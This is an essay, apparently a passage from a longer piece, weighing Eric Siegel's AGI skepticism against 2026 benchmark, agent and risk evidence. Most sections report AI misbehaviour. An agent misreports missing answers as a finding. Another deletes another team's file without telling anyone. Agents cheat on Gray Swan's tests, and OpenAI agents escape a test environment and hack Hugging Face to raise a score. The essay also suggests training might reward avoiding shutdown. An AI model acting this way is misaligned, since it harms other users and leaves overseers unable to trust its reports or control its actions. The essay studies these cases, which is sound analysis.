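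Siegel claims in Forbes that research is making no concrete headway, but he also holds this claim to a lower standard of evidence than claims of progress. Nobody has run the 10,000-task test, so by his standard nobody has established whether research is making progress.

### Breadth in late 2026

Nobody has yet run a test like Siegel's, but there is a good deal of narrower evidence. Chollet's ARC-AGI-3 is especially relevant, because it tests learning and Siegel himself wrote in Forbes in 2026 that the useful idea in LeCun's proposal was "adaptable", since we can measure how quickly a system becomes good at a task. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the benchmark in March, people could solve every environment and the leading models scored under 1 percent. The scores then rose quickly:

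| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Setup adapted to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Leading models at launch | under 1% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | – |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

*Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports the Fable 5.2 score. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, quoted in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, says Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of the levels. The levels are still puzzles, and a developer can prepare for a kind of puzzle once it is public. But models went from almost none to most of the available score in eight months on something close to a measure Siegel has endorsed.

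The year's most striking results were in mathematics. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98 percent on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard problems, and that it had already helped solve long-standing open problems. These results are weak evidence of breadth, since mathematics was already one of the models' best subjects. But helping to solve open problems is hard to reconcile with Siegel's view that computers can manage only mechanical, well-specified tasks. Mathematicians can specify exactly what counts as a proof, but a problem stays open because nobody has a mechanical way to solve it.

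The best recent evidence for Siegel comes from a study of ordinary office work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do. No model met the standard for employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. The two are roughly level on Epoch AI's general index, so models with similar overall scores can evidently differ a lot on real work.

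Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, describe a failure from an earlier round. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and limited their output so tightly that 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about those models. In general, models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that needed judgment.

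The phrase "no task" makes the models look a little worse than they are, because dropping the tasks that models can do leaves only those they fail. Before publishing the earlier round, Hong and her colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step.

### Autonomy in late 2026

Siegel prefers to measure a system by how much work it can do without a person. He predicted in Forbes in 2025 that the limit on full automation would "only very slowly budge". Epoch AI's results fit that prediction for research work, because someone still has to find and fix the mistakes in an output that meets 65 percent of the standard.

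Software engineering fits Siegel's AI paradox less well. The paradox assumes that a person reviews each piece of code an LLM writes. In "Rewriting Bun in Rust", from July 2026, Jarred Sumner describes moving the Bun project, about 535,000 lines of code, from one programming language to another in 11 days, with one engineer supervising Claude. Reading all of it would have meant reading about 80 lines a minute for ten hours a day, so the engineer cannot have reviewed every piece and must have relied heavily on automatic checks. Rewriting a program suits such checks unusually well, because the old version shows what the new one should do.

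Siegel cites a study by Trabucco and colleagues in which LLMs failed at web tasks 43 percent of the time. The study measures autonomy only roughly. People could complete only 89 percent of the tasks written by the best task-writing model, so even a perfect agent would have failed some of them, and the LLM judge was right about success only 82.6 percent of the time. Newer systems do better on harder work. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, at roughly 40 minutes per task. The two tests differ too much to show a trend, but a failure rate of around 27 percent on jobs of that length is still too high for most unsupervised work. Hale (2026), in *Research finds AI agents haven't quite mastered real-world browsing tasks*, reported that agents were still weak at browsing, but the article appeared the day Astra came out, so the research presumably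 covered earlier models.

An agent can also appear to succeed by cheating, so a company that applies Siegel's measure by counting the jobs an agent finishes alone will count fake successes too. The security startup Gray Swan tests for this in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, the test has 25 scenarios and repeats each variant five times. One agent, asked to free up space in a shared file store, deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and finished without reporting the deletion.

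GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives 4.1 percent for Fable 5.2, 50.9 percent for Grok 4.7 and 62.8 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. If everyday jobs offered the same opportunities to cheat, an agent with a 4.1 percent rate would have about a 65 percent chance of cheating at least once in 25 jobs, and an agent with a 0.8 percent rate would have about an 18 percent chance. The differences between models suggest that developers can do a lot to reduce cheating.

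### Existential risk

In 2019 Siegel also dismissed the fear that AI could destroy humanity, arguing that machines aren't advancing along a scale that leads past human intelligence and that people can switch them off. He still held this view in 2025, when he called the idea of technology taking on a life of its own a "ghost story".

But an AI system that is worse than people at many things could still do great damage if it were good enough at hacking, for example. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser in a controlled test, for about $1,000 each. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so there is no central way to shut down every copy.

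The danger also doesn't require malice. InternetUA reports that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test, in order to get a better score. OpenAI then built a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorized target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 percent of the time without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

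Switching a system off works only if someone notices the problem in time and can do without the system. The agent that deleted the other team's file left no report, and the more work a company hands over to agents, the more it loses by shutting them down. Training could also make agents harder to switch off. An agent cannot finish its task once it is switched off, so training that rewards finished tasks may favor behavior that avoids interruption. None of these incidents came close to threatening humanity, but they show how harm could happen without the kind of machine Siegel finds implausible.

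Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia. The worry is that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. Gray Swan's low figures for the best models are encouraging, but they are also test scores, so they can't fully settle that worry. Christiano's forecast is a personal judgment and could easily be wrong. But the process he fears requires neither a single scale of intelligence nor machines that wish people harm, so Siegel's argument about the spectrum does not refute his concern.

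## Who inflates the claims, and how other AGI skeptics differ

Siegel holds that machine learning is not heading toward AGI. He thinks so many people expect it because the story is hard to resist and several groups gain from telling it, rather than because the evidence supports it.

In Agiledrop's podcast interview *Are we headed towards an AI winter?* (2024), Siegel calls AGI the ghost story Mary Shelley would have written if she had known about algorithms. He writes in Forbes that an artificial human would give its makers ultimate power and even a kind of immortality, since they would have recreated themselves. He thinks language models made the story believable. They amaze him too, but he guesses the rest of the world is 10 or 20 times more excited than he is.

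### Companies, journalists and Gartner

In his Big Think course, Siegel says that OpenAI, Microsoft and Google have strong incentives to present their products as a panacea. He often singles out Sam Altman, who wrote around the start of 2025 that OpenAI knew how to build AGI and that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year. He calls Elon Musk one of the world's most effective transmitters of AGI hype.

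In *AI is a Big Fat Lie*, Siegel (2019) also complained that Musk, Bill Gates and Stephen Hawking were spreading fear of superintelligence although none of them was a machine learning expert. That complaint doesn't apply to experts who share the fear, such as Paul Christiano.

The same essay attacks Sophia, a talking robot made by Hanson Robotics. Sophia appeared on talk shows and on the covers of three fashion magazines, and Saudi Arabia made it a citizen. Siegel says its conversation consisted of scripts, canned lines and some basic chatbot replies. He compares it to the Mechanical Turk, an 18th-century chess machine with a human player hidden inside. The comparison suits Sophia but not LLMs, because no hidden person writes their answers. Sophia is an example of journalists falling for a stunt, but it offers little evidence about whether they are wrong today.

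Siegel's other examples from the press are weaker. He quotes Kelsey Piper, who wrote in Vox that models kept improving as developers made them bigger and trained them on more data, and that nobody had found the limit. Her claim is about measured results and can be true whether or not intelligence lies on a single scale. He also quotes Kevin Roose of The New York Times, who worried that AI might eventually carry out its own dangerous acts. Roose's worry seems less far-fetched now that OpenAI's agents have broken out of a test environment and hacked another company.

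Siegel has a better case against Gartner, a research firm that publishes a chart called the Hype Cycle. On this chart, every new technology climbs to a "Peak of Inflated Expectations", falls into a "Trough of Disillusionment", and then recovers to a productive plateau. Machine Learning Times' *The Agentic AI Hype Cycle Is Out Of Control* reprints his complaint that the chart makes overselling look normal and even helpful. He points out that Gartner never draws a plateau near the bottom of the chart, although some technologies deserve one. Because the chart shows every technology recovering, buyers cannot use it to identify bad ones.

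But Siegel relies on the same chart when he predicts that AI agents will plunge, since Gartner had put them at the peak. If the curve is a "one-size-fits-all stamp of approval", as he says, a technology's position on it is no evidence of what comes next. Later in the essay he writes that the combined wave of hype about generative AI and agents "has far from peaked", which is hard to reconcile with his prediction.

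### The accuracy fallacy

Siegel's best-documented complaint about the press concerns exaggerated reports of predictive accuracy, not AGI. In *The Media's Coverage of AI is Bogus* (Scientific American, 2019), he describes an "accuracy fallacy", in which researchers call some other measure of performance "accuracy" and journalists repeat the word. His main example is a Stanford study that claimed 91 percent accuracy in telling gay men from straight men by their photographs. The 91 percent came from an easier test, in which the model was given one gay man and one straight man and had to tell which was which. This figure equals AUC, a standard measure of how well a model trades off catching real cases against raising false alarms.

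Outside the laboratory, nobody supplies such pairs. The study put gay men at about 7 percent of men, so a group of 1,000 would include about 70 gay men and 930 straight men. Siegel says a model tuned to find two thirds of the gay men would be wrong about more than half of the men it flagged as gay.

The arithmetic supports him. If the scores in each group follow bell curves of equal width, a model with an AUC of 0.91 that catches 47 of the gay men will also flag about 66 straight men, so about 58 percent of its flags are wrong. It also misses 23 gay men, which brings its mistakes to 89 and its accuracy to about 91 percent. That matches the advertised figure only by coincidence. KDnuggets' *Accuracy Fallacy* (2019), a longer version of the essay, points out that calling every man straight would be more accurate, at 93 percent.

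The longer version also covers researchers who test a model on equal numbers of common and rare cases. The book *The Bestseller Code*, for example, claimed that an algorithm could spot bestsellers with 80 percent accuracy, but only one book in 200 was a bestseller. Out of 1,000 manuscripts, five would succeed. A model that is right about 80 percent of the bestsellers and 80 percent of the other books would flag four of those five and 199 of the rest, so a flagged manuscript would have just under a 2 percent chance of success. That is too low for a publisher to rely on when choosing what to publish, but it is about four times the usual chance, which might help an editor decide what to read first.

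Siegel goes too far when he says the evidence suggests that researchers are consciously setting a trap for the media. He shows that they used the wrong word, though in the Stanford case the measure they reported under it was valid. He doesn't show why they used that word.

### Whose forecasts came true

Musk's forecasts give Siegel plenty of support, because the predicted wait for AGI hardly shortened between April 2024 and January 2026. *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong* (Wadhwa and Marcus, 2022) reports that Musk expected AGI by 2029. In April 2024, he expected it "next year, within two years", if AGI means being smarter than the smartest human (Tangermann, *Elon Musk Says That Within Two Years*). A month later he said "next year". In the last weeks of 2025, Gizmodo's *Elon Musk Predicts AGI by 2026* (2025) noted that he had moved the date again, to as early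 as 2026. Fortune (2026) reported in January that he expected AGI that year.

Like Musk, other futurists have a poor record of predictions. In *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, Luu describes a 2022 review of predictions by futurists, including Ray Kurzweil, which found that both the predictions and the reasoning behind them were generally wrong.

Siegel is therefore right to distrust confident dates for AGI, but skeptics have misjudged progress too. Siegel himself thought in 2019 that talking machines were out of reach, and ChatGPT came out in 2022. In early 2025, Roose warned that nearly everyone was underestimating AGI (Columbia Journalism Review, 2025). His warning looks more credible after the rapid gains on ARC-AGI-3 in 2026.

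Siegel has made at least one dated forecast, in a $10 bet he described to Agiledrop. He and a childhood friend who works at Nvidia bet on when an unsupervised chatbot would serve customers as well as an ideal human agent in a limited field, such as wine or washing machine repair. The friend said one year and Siegel said six, or until about 2030. Twilio's assistant still needed people to handle its riskiest replies in 2026, so the friend's prediction was probably too early.

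### The third AI winter

Siegel expects hype to do three kinds of damage. Projects fail because managers have no definite improvement in mind, investors put in more money than the technology can repay, and disappointed executives then turn against the whole field. That backlash would be an AI winter, a period when AI loses funding and standing because it has disappointed people. It would be the third such winter; an earlier one lasted from the late 1980s to the mid-1990s. Siegel fears that companies would then abandon useful machine learning along with the myths.

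Siegel has less evidence that hype causes projects to fail, since he also blames poor planning, which could happen without any talk of AGI. A widely reported MIT study offers him only limited support. According to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Is there an AI Winter coming?* (2025), the study claimed that 95 percent of organizations saw no measurable return on their AI investments. Some may have had returns they failed to measure, and Siegel himself complains that companies rarely forecast the value of their predictive models.

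Siegel has also been vague about when the winter will come. In 2023 he wrote in Harvard Business Review that another era of disillusionment was "nigh". In February 2024 he said that a winter was "definitely coming", but not too quickly, because generative AI makes such good demonstrations. The data scientist Usama Fayyad was more precise, telling Siegel's Machine Learning Week conference on 23 June 2022 that he expected the third winter within five years, or by June 2027. He said that when he finished his doctorate in 1991, during the previous winter, no company would consider hiring someone who worked in AI.

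Some disillusionment with AI came in 2025. MIT Technology Review's *The great AI hype correction of 2025* (2025) called it a reckoning. According to Cambridge Judge Business School, the Bank of England warned that October of the dangers of an AI bubble bursting. Steve Hall of the advisory firm ISG was more optimistic, telling Fortune (2025) that an AI winter was a remote possibility and describing the moment as "early spring".

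In the AI winter Siegel fears, investors would cut funding and companies would give up on machine learning of every kind. His own essays from 2026 don't describe that happening either. In Forbes he mentions that Yann LeCun's new startup had just raised $1 billion in seed money, and in the autumn he called predictive AI "superhot again".

AI investment could still crash. Internet shares collapsed in 2000, but the internet kept spreading, and AI could follow the same course. That would support Siegel's warning about investment but not his view of what the technology can do.

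### What Siegel sells

Siegel stands to gain if companies take his advice. His company, Gooder AI, sells software for predictive AI, and he chairs a conference on hybrid AI. In Forbes he supports his claim of an "industrywide pivot" to hybrid AI by naming Netflix, Amazon, JPMorgan and Microsoft, all of which had agreed to speak at that conference. Companies that agree to speak about hybrid AI are likely to use it, so the list is weak evidence about the rest of the industry. The summary of *Predictive AI Thrives, Despite GenAI Stealing The Spotlight* (Siegel, 2026) describes generative and predictive AI as battling for resources, and Siegel's income depends mostly on predictive AI.

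This is a good reason to check his claims, but it doesn't refute them. The arithmetic behind the accuracy fallacy is the same whoever does it, and most of the examples in that essay are of people overselling predictive AI, his own specialty. The AI laboratories have far more money at stake than he does. Siegel makes the same point about LeCun and his billion-dollar seed round.

Siegel is less guarded when the excitement is about his own field. After the launch of Jev, which returns probabilities instead of text, he wrote that such models had taken the AI world by storm. According to a Machine Learning Times summary, he sees their ability to predict outcomes without task-specific training as "eliminating a major barrier". Ewerlöf (2026), in *The rise and fall of Jev hype*, calls the same episode mass hysteria, describes Jev as basically a general-purpose classifier, and cites a benchmark in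 which the lack of special training made it less useful. Siegel does, however, ask in his second essay on Jev exactly how much money it will make.

Some skeptics think Siegel defends the wrong kind of AI. In *AI Snake Oil*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also distinguish predictive from generative AI, but they reach almost the opposite verdict. Collins (2026), in *Narayanan and Kapoor's AI Snake Oil*, sums up their view of predictive AI as "it isn't any good" and says they are much more positive about generative AI. Karpf, in *On "Trusting the Data" and the specter of AI-induced decision paralysis*, calls predictive AI a new label for the Big Data bubble of 10 to 15 years ago. He argues that the data are bad and the predictions are too unreliable to use without a human in the loop. If that were generally true, Siegel's AI paradox would not hold, because it depends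 on predictive models that run unsupervised.

The disagreement is partly about which predictions people have in mind. Collins mentions predicting whether a defendant will breach bail, where a mistake could keep someone in jail. Siegel prefers the examples of card payments and parcels, where most mistakes cost little, and he agrees that many human behaviors "defy reliable prediction". But his list of suitable uses also includes credit approval and insurance. A bank that sets its threshold by its own costs and profits may leave out the harm to an honest applicant it turns down. Siegel knows that such models can treat people unfairly, since he teaches a lesson on bias in predictive AI, but he usually measures success by value to the company.

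### Other reasons to doubt AGI

Siegel's main complaint about AGI, as a practitioner, is that it distracts companies from technology that already works. He calls himself "very bullish" on machine learning. Other skeptics have different complaints and goals.

Erik Larson's argument in *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* is close to Siegel's. Mind Matters' *Isn't It Time for an Artificial Intelligence Reality Check?* (2021) sets out his view that narrow AI does not lead to general intelligence. Larson argues that computers can deduce consequences from rules and generalize from examples, but nobody knows how to program them to guess the best explanation for something unexpected. A cook makes such a guess when he smells smoke, sees that the oven is off, and checks the toaster. Larson wants basic research on this kind of inference. His argument is easier to test than Siegel's, but it is much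 less convincing now because coding agents routinely guess why a program has failed and then test the guess.

Gary Marcus doubts that LLMs will lead to AGI, but he doesn't reject the idea of AGI. He has long wanted researchers to combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. He and the entrepreneur Vivek Wadhwa offered Musk a $500,000 bet against AGI by 2029. That bet would require both sides to agree on what counts as AGI, whereas Siegel's $10 bet is only about chatbots in narrow fields.

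Melanie Mitchell questions whether even human intelligence is general. In her 2024 Science essay, she describes it as a mixture of general and specialized abilities, mostly adapted to the conditions in which people evolved. She wants long-term scientific study of intelligence to settle the debate.

LeCun, Philippe Wyder and their coauthors also see human intelligence as specialized, and they propose replacing AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence". According to Siegel's summary in Forbes, such a system could learn to outperform people at anything people can do, one task at a time, as well as learn useful tasks that people can't do. It would first learn from very large datasets by self-supervised learning, as LLMs do, and then specialize. The paper's example is that one AI should fold proteins and another should fold laundry. Siegel welcomes the specialization but distrusts the name,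 because "superhuman" and "intelligence" still suggest science fiction and appeal to investors.

Siegel calls AGI infeasible in the title of his essay and recommends LeCun's goal instead. He overlooks a bigger problem, which is that this goal may not be much easier. AGI requires one system that can do every human task, while LeCun's proposal requires a system that can learn any of them. If no machine can run a Fortune 500 company, both goals are out of reach. If a machine can learn any task quickly, a company could train a separate copy for each one and have something close to AGI.

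The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna are more concerned with power. In an extract from their book *The AI Con*, published in Live Science, they argue that the fuzzy definitions of AGI only feed corporate hype. They think promises of machines that can do anything help companies gain power and give governments an excuse to neglect their duties to people. The AI Now Institute, a policy research group, similarly argues that companies present AGI as the next step after today's chatbots based on little more than speculation. Siegel shares their dislike of the hype but not their politics, since he wants companies to automate more work with better-chosen tools.

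Will Douglas Heaven, a senior editor at MIT Technology Review, likens belief in AGI to a conspiracy theory. Mind Matters' *At tech mag* quotes his report that Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, is said to have led chants of "Feel the AGI!" at meetings. The comparison fits the mood at some companies, but people there also built models that Siegel never expected to see in his lifetime, so their fervor is poor evidence that they are wrong.

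Other skeptics think the focus on AGI leads to bad policy. Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance, argues that "AI" covers many uses of computing and that governments should regulate particular uses, much as Siegel argued in 2019. According to the Berkman Klein Center (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor say AGI is not a clear threshold that anyone can act on. They also say AI's effects will depend on how it spreads over the long term. Siegel likewise writes in Forbes that social inertia slows automation. In NYU Tandon's *AGI's ETA*, the computer scientist Julian Togelius calls AGI a convenient fiction and fears that people will leave so much thinking to AI that little room remains for human excellence. Siegel fears nearly the opposite, that companies disappointed by AGI will automate too little.
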